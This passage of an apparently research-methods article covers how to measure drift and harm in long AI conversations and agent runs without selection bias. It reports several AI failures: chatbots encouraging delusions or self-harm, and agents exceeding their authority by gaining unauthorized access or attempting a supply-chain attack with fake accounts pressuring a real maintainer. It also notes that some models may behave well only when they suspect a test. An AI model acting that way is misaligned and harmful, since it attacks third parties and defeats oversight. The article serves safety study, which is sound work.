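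The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is much fairer than comparing either model with the original replies, but it may still exaggerate the improvement. The windows come mostly from GPT-4o's failures, so they contain many messages that GPT-4o handles badly. A model that failed just as often overall, but on different messages, would look better on this test. This selection is less of a problem when comparing two newer models. Grok 4.20 gave delusional replies about 70 percent of the time on the same histories, and its large gap from GPT-5.4 is hard to attribute to how the team chose those histories.

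In the same study, the team tested the effect of conversation length more directly by giving GPT-5.4 the same windows with up to 400 earlier messages added. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. The share of delusional replies rose by about 4 points for every 100 messages added, after adjusting for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behavior.

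Because the researchers controlled how much history the model saw, how the conversations originally ended can't produce this trend by itself. But only long conversations have 350 earlier messages to add, so the main analysis compares different sets of windows at different lengths. A second analysis avoids this problem by using the same windows at every length. The added messages still came from people in delusional spirals, so the rise could reflect what those messages contained rather than how many there were.

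### Conversations generated without knowing the ending

Researchers can avoid selecting on harm by generating conversations and analyzing all of them. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this for three open models, including Llama 3.3 70B, in *The Assistant Axis*. They recorded each model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes, while it answered questions normally and while it played 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a demon. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average activations for the characters to the average activations for normal answers. A reply's position along this axis shows roughly how far the model has moved from behaving like an ordinary assistant.

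The team then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. In conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed close to their normal position. In therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness, they moved steadily away from it. The average at each turn includes every conversation that lasted that long, whatever happened in it, so selecting on outcomes did not cause the movement.

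However, the simulated users may have driven the movement. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only about 10 percent of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message. If so, a model could seem to drift only because users asked for stranger things as the conversation went on. The team could check this by sending the late messages in new conversations.

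They also tested whether a model's position predicts harmful answers. They combined the 275 characters with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and followed each with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The further a model was from its normal position in the first turn, the more often it answered the harmful questions, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Unlike the chat logs from harmed users, this analysis includes openings that led to few harmful answers as well as those that led to many.

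A correlation of this size means that the model's position explains 15 to 27 percent of the variation in harmful answers. Some of the rest depends on which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The correlation would probably be weaker in ordinary conversations, where models vary much less than they do across 275 assigned characters. Every test had only two turns, so the correlation is not evidence of gradual drift.

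Intervening on the position gives stronger evidence that it matters. When Lu and colleagues limited how far the activations could move from the assistant, harmful answers to prompts that used a character to get around safeguards fell by nearly 60 percent. They also present conversations in which a model encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts, and show that it behaved better when they replayed the user's messages with the limit. Since they chose these conversations as examples of failure, some improvement might appear in any replay, and replaying them without the limit would show how much.

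In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) removed the influence of an escalating user by drawing user messages from the same pool whatever the models replied. They assigned characters to seven models, held conversations of more than 100 rounds, and added test questions at ten points in each conversation. The models gradually lost their assigned characters and came to resemble the same models with no character. They also refused more of the unsafe requests, so drift can make a model safer. The models lost their characters faster when users asked for help with ordinary tasks than when users asked about the character, which again suggests that models adapt to what the conversation is about.

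In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into numbers representing its content and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies started out much like other models' replies but ended in a region characteristic of that model. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors. Similar regions appeared when they removed the instructions to take sides and, for selected models, when they repeated the debates. They included debates regardless of where they ended, so the results are good evidence that the models' replies change over a conversation.

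After each turn, the models rated their own support for the topic from 1 to 5, and these ratings did not consistently move toward the extremes. In debates between different models, those from the Gemini, GPT and Qwen families tended to become more neutral, while Grok remained strongly supportive. The models also influenced each other's style. For example, Claude Haiku's partners began to comment more on the conversation itself. In general, the final replies of two different models were 23.6 percent closer together when they debated each other than when each debated itself. Some of that closeness may arise because both replies belong to the same conversation and address the same points.

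None of these experiments shows how often drift leads to harm in ordinary use. Lu and colleagues chose the subjects and invented the users, and Ko and Geiping had no human users at all. Simulated users may keep pressing when real people would lose interest, ask a friend or go to bed. They may also lack what makes real cases dangerous, such as returning to the same belief every day for months.

### Why researchers still need the harmful cases

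Real cases can supply that kind of detail. The logs that Moore and colleagues collected include a conversation of 5,067 messages, while the simulated conversations in the Assistant Axis study had at most 15 turns. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, which researchers can't ethically recreate with a vulnerable person.

The logs also contain behaviors that a designer of simulations might not think to include. One participant repeatedly pasted a ritual message into new conversations to bring back the chatbot's personality. Another started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. A safety team can test whether a new model goes along with these behaviors without first knowing how common they are.

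Estimating risk also requires data on people who used chatbots in similar ways and weren't harmed, as in case-control studies. Moore and colleagues ask AI companies to share data on borderline cases as well as confirmed harm, including worrying patterns of use that led to no reported injury. The companies may be the only ones able to supply many such cases, since people who weren't harmed have little reason to send their logs to researchers.

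## Estimating how much of an observed trend the filter explains

A team that still has its discarded runs should first average the change in score over all runs, kept and discarded, which measures drift directly. But an average near zero can hide a minority of conversations that escalate while others improve. The team can check whether the kept runs climb more than expected by chance by simulating runs without drift, applying the same filter and comparing the results.

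### Filtering a simulated log

The team first writes its filter as a rule that a computer can apply. The rule must cover every step that removed runs, such as a minimum length or the deletion of runs that timed out. If someone picked striking cases by eye, no simulation can repeat the choice, so the team has to select again by an explicit rule.

The estimate next needs a statistic that the filter doesn't fix in advance. The rise between turns three and eight is a better choice than the rise from the first turn to the last, most of which the filter guarantees.

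The simulated runs should resemble the real ones in everything except drift, so the team estimates their properties from all the runs, or from a random sample. Let C(k) be the covariance between two scores that are k turns apart in the same run. For gaps of one turn or more, a simple model is

C(k) = B + M × rᵏ

B is the variance of lasting differences between runs, such as their topics. M is the variance of influences that carry over from turn to turn but fade, and r is the share of such an influence that remains after one turn. The total variance of the scores is B + M plus the variance of temporary noise. If some runs really escalate, they will raise these estimates, and the null model will account for part of the effect the team is looking for.

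The team then simulates perhaps 1,000 logs, each the size of the real one, and applies the same filter to each. It reports the real trend next to the range that contains 95 percent of the simulated trends, and does the same for the number of runs that passed the filter.

The pass count can be checked against a null model of independent scores without a simulation. In the team's 1,000 conversations, 70 percent began low and 10 percent ended high. If first and last scores were unrelated, about 70 conversations would have passed, but only 40 did. Conversations that began low were therefore less likely than others to end high, which the null model can't reproduce.

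A simulation can also show whether the test would detect real drift. Boettiger and Hastings checked this for collapses, using the simulated records from their model-based test. They fitted the simulation to a laboratory population of water fleas and set the alarm threshold to give 5 percent false alarms. At that threshold, looking for a trend in variance detected only 5 percent of the collapses, which is no better than chance, so finding no trend would not have been evidence against a collapse. Comparing the fit of the two models detected 34 percent.

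Simulation is slow when very few runs pass the filter. If one run in 100,000 passes, a team needs to simulate about ten million runs to keep 100. Aguilar, Baron and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling rare trajectories using stochastic bridges*, avoid this by simulating backwards from the selected ending. The probability of stepping back from score y to score x is the ordinary probability of moving from x to y, multiplied by the probability of being at x at that time and divided by the probability of being at y one step later. The method then weights each backward run to restore its true frequency. It requires knowing the probability of each score at each turn, which is easy for a random walk but unrealistic for whole transcripts.

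### How the verdict depends on the null

Suppose a larger log has 10,000 conversations of ten turns. At every turn the scores average 3, with a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between neighboring scores is 0.5. The filter again requires a first score of 2 or less and a last score of 7 or more. It keeps 74 conversations, whose average score rises by 1.9 points between turns three and eight. The table shows what the team would expect under each of four null models, assuming normally distributed scores and ignoring the limits of the 0-to-10 scale.

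| Null model | Expected to pass | Expected rise, turns 3 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 70 | 0 |
| A fixed level for each conversation, plus noise | 6 | 0 |
| Mean reversion | 70 | 1.7 |
| Random walk with steps of the observed size | 465 | 5.1 |

If the team assumes independent draws, the rise looks like clear evidence of escalation, because 95 percent of simulated values would lie between about −0.7 and 0.7. If it assumes fixed levels, it would report twelve times as many climbing conversations as expected. If it assumes a random walk, it might conclude that the chatbot resists drift, because far fewer conversations passed the filter than expected and their scores rose less. The observed count and rise are both consistent with mean reversion, which gives simulated ranges of about 54 to 86 passing conversations and a rise of 1.1 to 2.3 points.

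We can use the full log to choose the appropriate null. A correlation that fades as the gap between turns grows suggests mean reversion, while one that stays at 0.5 suggests fixed levels. A constant standard deviation rules out a random walk, which would have increased it from 2 to more than 6 by turn ten.

A null can also come from real runs of the same model with the suspected cause removed. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models choose which chemical and biological experiments to run next. The models kept proposing candidates close to those they had already tried. When the researchers removed the record of earlier results from the prompt, the models explored again, which points to that record as the cause.

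If a team suspects that accumulated conversation makes its chatbot more harmful, it can send each user message in a new session, score the replies, put them back in their original order and apply the filter. These artificial runs keep the real topics, users and judging errors, so the team doesn't have to model them. But users wrote their later messages in response to the original replies. If the chatbot's early replies encouraged users to ask for worse things, the artificial runs will include that escalation too, and comparing them with the original conversations will miss it.

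### Two shuffling tests that mislead

Shuffling appeals to researchers because it seems to need no model, but shuffling the scores within each kept run can't separate a trend the filter created from a real one. This test puts the scores in random order many times, recalculates the trend each time, and counts how often the shuffled trend is as large as the observed one. The shuffling removes both kinds of trend, so a trend created by the filter is still counted as significant.

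If scores were independent, the 70 or so kept conversations in the example would average 0.7 at the first turn, 3 at the turns in between, and 7.7 at the last. Shuffling moves the extreme scores to random turns, so the expected difference between last and first becomes zero. The observed difference of 7 points is then about 16 standard errors from the shuffled average, even though no score affected any other. Looking only at the middle turns doesn't solve the problem if scores revert to a mean, because the filter still creates a rise of 1.7 points between turns three and eight, which is about four standard errors from zero.

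Reordering data can mislead even without a filter. Boettiger and Hastings warn that reordering destroys the natural correlation between neighboring points, so a chance excursion lasting several turns looks too orderly to be random.

The other version shuffles the turn-to-turn changes in score and adds them back up from the original first score. The changes have the same sum in any order, so every shuffled run has the same net rise as the real one. The net rise can therefore never be significant, however much real drift there is.

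This test can still check when the rise happened if the scores follow a random walk. In the ten-step walk that turned upward halfway through, the kept runs rose faster in the second half, whereas shuffling the changes would make the slopes of the two halves equal on average. With 40 kept runs, the difference in slope would be about three standard errors. If the scores are mean-reverting, the test gives false positives because the filter itself concentrates the rise near the end.

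### A test for a monitor's risk score

Some monitors report an estimated chance of a harmful ending rather than a score for each reply. If this estimate, p, is a calibrated probability that uses everything known so far, its average movement over all runs must equal the average fall in its uncertainty (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*). Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p over a run, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. The rule holds without any null model of the conversations.

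The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals

(2pₜ − 1) × (pₜ − pₜ₊₁)

The first factor is known at step t. The second has mean zero given everything that has happened so far, because the chance is a martingale, so the product also has mean zero.

In their example, someone watches two coin tosses and reports the chance of two heads. The chance starts at 25 percent, so the initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

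The rule applies only to the full set of runs. In the team's study, the chance of a harmful ending after a low start is 5.7 percent, so the expected movement is 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054. In a kept conversation, that chance has to rise from 5.7 to 100 percent in nine steps. The sum of squares is smallest when the steps are equal, and even then the movement is 0.099, so a team that ran the test only on kept conversations would reject a perfect monitor every time.

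The team runs the test by subtracting the fall in uncertainty from the squared change at every step, averaging the differences and dividing the average by its standard error. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this only when the total movement across the data is at least 3, a rule of thumb they found by simulation. At 0.054 of movement per conversation, reaching 3 takes about 56 conversations with a low start.

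A violation is evidence about the monitor and doesn't show that the chatbot drifts. Too much movement means the readings tend to fall back toward 50 percent, as they do when a monitor gives too much weight to the latest reply or too little to earlier ones. Too little movement means the monitor gives too little weight to new evidence or too much to its earlier estimate. Augenblick and Rabin found 20 percent too much movement in forecasts of geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people.

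A monitor can fail this test and still be calibrated in the usual sense, that harm follows 30 percent of its 30 percent readings. For example, a monitor that judges each reply alone could be calibrated even if its readings swing back and forth throughout a conversation. Passing doesn't prove much either, since a monitor can pass while overlooking some of the evidence, and errors in opposite directions may cancel. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found such opposite errors in people, who overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*). Because a total can hide these errors, a team should also report the result turn by turn.

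Noise in the readings always adds movement, by 2σ² per step if its standard deviation is σ. Noise with a standard deviation of three percentage points would add 0.016 over nine steps, or 30 percent of the movement expected in the team's study. Erratic readings from the monitor itself are a fault worth detecting, but if a second model estimated the probabilities by reading transcripts, the noise may come from that model.

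Akke and colleagues faced the second situation, because a judge model inferred their models' beliefs from written reasoning. They added noise to the beliefs of a simulated agent that updated perfectly, and the ordinary test gave an excess of 0.024 per step, close to the 0.025 the formula predicts. Their correction uses the fact that one noisy reading affects two consecutive changes in opposite directions. It brought the excess to −0.001, indistinguishable from zero. The real models' beliefs still moved too much after the correction. The correction assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated, and it would also remove part of any real overreaction that the model reversed at the next step.

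He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use a related test that regresses the change in a belief on the belief before the change. A positive slope, which they call entrenchment, means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. They found entrenchment widely when models reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and paper reviews. They didn't correct for noise, but noise can't explain the positive slopes, because regression to the mean would push the slope down.

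### When the discarded runs are gone

A team that has deleted its discarded runs, or never had them, can still work out which values of the overall drift are possible. The 2025 paper *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* gives an example with six units whose values lie between 0 and 1, of which a researcher sees only three: 0.1, 0 and 0.2. Setting the missing values all to 0 gives an overall mean of 0.05, and setting them all to 1 gives 0.55, so the true mean must lie between the two. In the example it is 0.417, far above the observed mean of 0.1.

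For the team's study, suppose only the 40 kept conversations survive, with an average rise of 7 points. Each discarded conversation could have fallen by as much as 10 points or risen by as much as 8, since a larger rise would have passed the filter. The average change over all 1,000 then lies between −9.3 and 8.0. If the team also recorded that 700 conversations began low and 100 ended high, it can work out how many failed at the start, at the end or at both, which narrows the range to between −3.6 and 6.6. Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, similarly tighten estimates using facts about the whole population, such as survey response rates.

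A larger sample of kept runs would not narrow this range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that such problems persist until researchers collect a different and better kind of data, such as data with fewer missing values.

The wide range is the correct answer for the team, because the 40 selected conversations provide very little information about the other 960. The usual objection is that bounds this wide are useless. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 and gave them up as too conservative. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defends such bounds and criticizes what he calls incredible certitude, the habit of reporting exact answers that rest on unsupported assumptions.

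Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by adding an assumption and varying its strength. In the example with six units, the researcher might assume that the average of the missing values is within 0.2 of the average of the observed ones. The mean would then lie between 0.05 and 0.20, which excludes the true value. The range includes the true value only if the assumption allows a difference of at least 0.63. The team can also calculate how large a change in the discarded conversations would cancel its result. If the 960 discarded conversations fell by 0.29 points on average, the overall drift would be zero. A fall that small is plausible, so the kept conversations are weak evidence of overall drift.

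Weighting is more powerful when the selection left some runs of every kind. Each kept run counts in inverse proportion to its probability of selection, so a run with a 5 percent chance of being kept stands for 20 runs. If Yᵢ is the change in run i and πᵢ is its probability of selection, the estimated average change is

Σ(Yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ)

Suppose a company stores all 100 conversations that ended in harm and a random 45 of the 900 that didn't. Scores rose by 4.5 points on average in the first group and fell by 0.5 in the second. Across the 145 stored conversations, the unweighted average is a rise of 2.9 points. If each conversation in the second group is given a weight of 20, because only 1 in 20 was stored, and each in the first group a weight of 1, the estimated drift is zero.

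Weighting can't correct for selection if some kinds of run had no chance of being selected. The team's filter kept none of the conversations that failed it, so none are available to weight up. Gabriel, Sachs and Sjölander (2020), in *Causal bounds for outcome-dependent sampling in observational studies*, similarly require for their bounds that the chance of selection be above 0 and below 1 at every value of the outcome. They also say that knowing how common the outcome is can be enough to reconstruct the full data, but only if selection depends on nothing but the outcome. Chat logs from harmed users don't meet this second condition either, because whether a case comes to light may depend partly on a persistent relative or an interested journalist.

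The probability that a run was kept is often unknown. When it depends on the outcome, the observed data generally can't reveal it, as *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) points out. A researcher may still be willing to assume that no run was more than, say, nine times as likely to be kept as any other. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) applied that limit to the mathematics scores of 847 Aymara students in Chile who had taken a university admission test. Their mean score was 502, and the mean if every Aymara student had taken the test could be anywhere from 410 to 591. Assuming that scores across all Aymara students are distributed symmetrically narrows this to between 426 and 578.

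### Why the filter's share may not be a single number

Even with complete data, "the share due to the filter" can have more than one correct value. In the ten-step walk with an up-probability of 0.6, the true drift over all runs is 0.20 per step. The kept runs rise by 0.66 per step, and would have risen by 0.64 without any drift. The filter's contribution is therefore 0.46 per step if we subtract the true drift from the kept runs' rise, or 0.64 if we count the rise that filtering produces without drift.

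Removing the filter lowers the slope from 0.66 to 0.20, so by this measure the filter accounts for 70 percent of the slope. Removing the drift and leaving the filter in place lowers the slope only to 0.64, so the filter can produce 97 percent of it by itself. Both calculations are right, but they differ because either the filter or the drift can produce many of the same upward steps. The size of each contribution therefore depends on which one the team removes first.

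The kept runs alone are not enough to estimate even these two figures. A filter and a built-in drift can produce the same paths, so the filter could account for all of the observed trend or none of it.

A team can avoid the ambiguity by reporting each quantity separately. For the walk, these are the three slopes above and the pass rate, which is 16.7 percent with the drift and 5.5 percent without it. If several null models fit the full log about equally well, the team should report the expected slope and pass rate under each. If the discarded runs are lost, it should report the bounds on overall drift and how much the missing runs would have to differ from the kept ones to change the conclusion.

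## Study designs that do not select on the outcome

A team that has not yet collected its data can avoid most of these corrections by choosing runs without regard to how they end. The simplest designs show only whether behavior changes over a run. Others can show whether an early pattern predicts harm, or what caused the harm, but these stronger claims usually take more work to support.

### Scoring every run

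In one design, researchers fix the number and length of runs in advance, score every step of every run, and average the scores at each step. This measures drift directly. It requires one judgment per step, so 1,000 conversations of ten turns need 10,000 scores. If runs stop at the first harmful reply, researchers instead report the hazard at each turn, which is the share of runs reaching that turn that produce a harmful reply there.

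Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used this design to test whether agents stray from an assigned objective. Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio for 30 steps with instructions to maximize profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to cut emissions instead. The drift score was 0 when the whole budget was in stocks that served the assigned goal and 1 when the whole budget was in stocks that served the other goal. The researchers ran each model ten times and averaged all the runs. GPT-4o mini drifted, but the newer models, all from 2025, showed almost no drift.

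### Following every run from a fixed turn

Even a full set of scores can mislead if researchers group the runs by something that happens partway through. Suppose that 10 percent of the remaining conversations end after each turn, and that at each turn the user has a 10 percent chance of sending a romantic message, which has no effect on the conversation. Conversations with at least one romantic message will last 14.3 turns on average, and those without one will last 5.3. The difference arises because longer conversations have more turns in which a romantic message can occur, but it could be mistaken for evidence that romance prolongs conversations. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because a conversation counted as romantic cannot have ended before its first romantic message.

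Landmark analysis removes the problem. The team picks a turn in advance, say turn five, and includes every conversation that continues past it. It classifies each conversation by what happened up to that turn, then follows it to the end. In the example, both groups last another ten turns on average. If the outcome is a first harmful reply, the team also leaves out conversations that already had one by the chosen turn. This exclusion depends only on earlier turns, so the later turns may or may not include a harmful reply.

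The result shows how much more often harm follows one kind of history than another, which a monitor could know at turn five. Huang and colleagues in effect made this comparison at turn one in the EUDAIMONIA benchmark, and found that a first reply that broke a rule predicted more violations later. That doesn't show that the first violation caused the others, since some topics may lead to violations throughout a conversation.

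A landmark analysis needs no new runs, but it excludes runs that end before the landmark. In Ozmen and Majumdar's data, a landmark at turn five would exclude most of the successful attacks. Repeating the analysis at turns one, two and three would show whether the prediction also holds for attacks that succeed quickly.

### Comparing harmful runs with runs still at risk

When harm is rare, most of the work in a landmark analysis goes into labeling conversations without harm. Case-control sampling avoids much of that work. For each conversation that becomes harmful at some turn, the team randomly draws a few controls from all the conversations still at risk at that turn. It cuts the transcripts of the case and its controls just before that turn, then has someone label them without knowing which are cases.

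Suppose 20,000 conversations reach turn eight without harm. Scores climbed earlier in 4,000 of them, and the hazard at turn eight is 1 percent after a climb and 0.25 percent otherwise. About 40 conversations in each group will turn harmful. The team reads these 80 cases and 320 controls, of which about 64 will have climbed. The odds of an earlier climb are 40 to 40 among the cases and 64 to 256 among the controls. The odds ratio is therefore 4, which equals the ratio of the two hazards.

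This works because the sizes of the groups cancel. If N₁ runs at risk have the pattern and N₀ do not, with hazards h₁ and h₀, then

(N₁h₁/N₀h₀)/(N₁/N₀) = h₁/h₀

With four controls per case, the team reads 400 histories instead of 20,000 and keeps roughly 80 percent of the precision. It can't estimate the hazards themselves from the sample alone, but if it also recorded that 20,000 conversations were at risk, it can calculate the overall hazard as 80 in 20,000, or 0.4 percent.

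Controls have to come from the same turn as the cases, because otherwise the two groups will differ in how long they had to develop the pattern. They should also include conversations that become harmful later. Leaving those out would select controls by how they end, although this matters little when harm is very rare.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model could detect that an agent was beyond recovery. They used a sample of this general kind, with equal numbers of failed and successful runs and the endings hidden.

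### Reading a sample when failures are rare

When harm is as rare as the severe reality distortion that Sharma and colleagues measured, scoring every run with a careful judge may be too expensive. A team can instead score a sample of the runs, as long as it knows each run's chance of being scored.

For example, a classifier flags 2,000 of 100,000 conversations. The team reads all 2,000 and finds 150 harmful ones. It also reads a random 2,000 of the 98,000 that the classifier did not flag, and finds two harmful ones. Each of those two stands for 49 conversations, so the estimated total is 150 + 98 = 248, or about 0.25 percent of all conversations.

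The standard error of that total is about 69. Reading 4,000 conversations chosen at random would give a standard error of about 79, so the classifier hardly improves the estimate of the rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the harmful conversations the classifier missed. The team does gain more harmful conversations to study, 152 instead of about ten. A team that read only the flagged conversations would have missed two-fifths of the harmful ones without knowing it.

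Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for much rarer events, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. This search missed a further set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

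Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts could not have checked the first stage very closely. If the company had read a million of them and found no incidents, the number missed could still have been as high as about 1,400. The better safeguard is that the first stage looked for signs of internet access, which an agent needs to break into an outside system. This filter should miss few incidents if the transcripts reliably record those signs.

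### Restarting a run from each point

A team can use prefix resampling to find out which part of a run changed the likely outcome. The team restores a recorded conversation to its state after turn one, including any files the model had changed, and continues it to the end 100 times. The share of continuations that end in harm is an estimate of the chance of harm after turn one. The team then repeats this for each later turn. For a chain of thought, it restarts after each sentence and counts the final answers.

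Suppose 5 of 100 continuations end in harm when the team restarts after turn three, and 41 of 100 do when it restarts after turn four. The estimated chance of harm has risen by 36 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. Each restart after turn three generates a new turn four, so the 5 percent is an average over the possible versions of that turn. The 36 points measure how much more likely harm was after the actual turn four than after an average one. To separate the effect of the user's message from that of the chatbot's reply, the team would also restart between the two.

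The chance of harm must reach 100 percent by the end of a harmful run, so a rise is not evidence of drift. Researchers can still locate the rise by resampling continuations from different points in the run. These continuations can end in any way, so choosing a harmful run doesn't bias the estimate at each point. Researchers can also resample from harmless runs to see whether similar turns raise the risk there.

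*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies the idea to failed agents by resampling one step from the same model and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its tests used synthetic processes with known answers. Nobody knows the true effect of a step in real agents, so Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tested whether the method gives the same answer when run twice.

Zhang took 172 turns from 43 runs of a small model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each turn, Zhang continued the run 16 times after the original action and 16 times after each of four alternatives, then repeated the procedure with new random seeds, for 27,520 continuations in all. The effect of the original action was its success rate minus the average for the four alternatives. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.74, but their rank correlation was only 0.33. In the second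 set, the effect was clearly different from zero at only 3 of the 172 turns.

Sampling error accounts for most of that. With n continuations per action and success rates near 50 percent, the variance of the estimated effect is 0.25/n for the original action plus 0.25/(4n) for the average of the four alternatives. At n = 16, the standard error is 14 percentage points, which makes a 95 percent interval about 55 points wide, close to Zhang's median width of 59. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 125 continuations per action, or 625 per turn.

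Zhang also examined whether a different action could have rescued 30 failed runs. Zhang reran the original action as well as the alternatives, because an action that failed once may succeed when repeated. If the original action succeeds 40 percent of the time and an alternative succeeds 45 percent, the improvement is 5 percentage points, but comparing the alternative with the recorded failure would make it look like 45. Zhang chose alternatives using one set of continuations and measured their success on a second set, so that a lucky choice could not inflate the result.

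Replacing a turn with the chosen alternative raised success by 8.5 points (interval 0.6 to 20.6) when the turn was picked because the model lacked confidence there. Picking the turn this way instead of at random added 3.3 points (−2.1 to 13.3), which could easily be chance. So if changing a turn rescues a run, that is weak evidence that the run went wrong at that turn, because changing a different turn might also have rescued it.

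### Turning one incident into a rate

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that some agents had acted against real people during a cybersecurity exercise. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that a target may install). It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

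UK AISI could count the runs without an incident. Its *Incident Report* gives 10 runs with unsanctioned action out of 122 across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives 9 out of 43 for Mythos 5, or 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 11 to 35 percent.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the most serious transcript from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. In long runs, software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary so that the model can keep working. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a second model simulated the results of its commands so that nothing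 reached the internet. The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 per model.

With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs, so its true rate of continuing from that point is probably at least 86 percent. The original decision to continue was evidently not a fluke. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. They could attribute the drop to the added section because they chose what the summary contained.

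These rates apply only once a run has reached that point, and one transcript out of 43 is poor evidence of how often that happens. The researchers also counted preparation for an attack as continuing, which raises the rates. The original summary had called the people "personas", and the researchers replaced such wording throughout, so even the replays with no clarifications were not exact reruns. The other models they tested started from a history written by Mythos 5, which some of them might never have produced.

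The replays also contain evidence of drift. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after each turn of the 25 runs with all the clarifications. As the runs went on, it answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although nothing in the evidence supported this. The researchers chose the runs by their common starting point and excluded none because of how it ended.

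To study more than a single history, the researchers built 100 simulated scenarios, each with a security challenge and an outside party that the agent had no permission to attack. They scored every run by how far the agent went. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outside party.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
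| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

In the runs without an attack, Opus 5 mostly gave up because it judged an attack harmful or outside its task, while Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack where attacking is easier, even though it attacked in none of the runs.

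Opus 4.8's rate is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs filled the model's context window before reaching the turn limit. The decline from Mythos 5 to later Anthropic models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2 percent of runs, and the newer models mentioned this much more often, so they may have behaved well because they suspected a test. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent rate may not predict what it would do on a real network.

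### Assigning the history

A team that restarts from recorded runs can study only histories that happened to occur. It can learn more about causes by writing the histories itself and assigning them. The SycoLens control, which deletes a single line of user pressure, is a small example.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a model that has just said "no" many times becomes more likely to say it again. Twelve models made yes-or-no judgments about code, forum comments and meals. They judged each item both in a new conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments, which were 90 percent "no", 90 percent "yes" or evenly split. Every item appeared under every condition, so the mix of items could not produce a trend.

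Temkit found that the history moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, toward whichever verdict dominated the history. Items on which a model had been undecided shifted about twice as much as the rest. The shift was the same size after 5 judgments as after 50, so any build-up must happen within the first five, which the experiment did not cover.

Two details weaken the result. By the paper's formula, a shift toward the history should score positive, but the results list it as negative, so readers have to rely on Temkit's description for the direction of the effect. Temkit also excluded the 7 percent of answers that a program could not read as yes or no, which filters on the outcome. If all of those answers had gone against the effect, its standardized size would fall from 0.17 to 0.025.

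Menon and colleagues assigned histories to models in their stock-trading experiment. The models took over for ten steps from a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, mostly moved further from the goal after taking over. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it.

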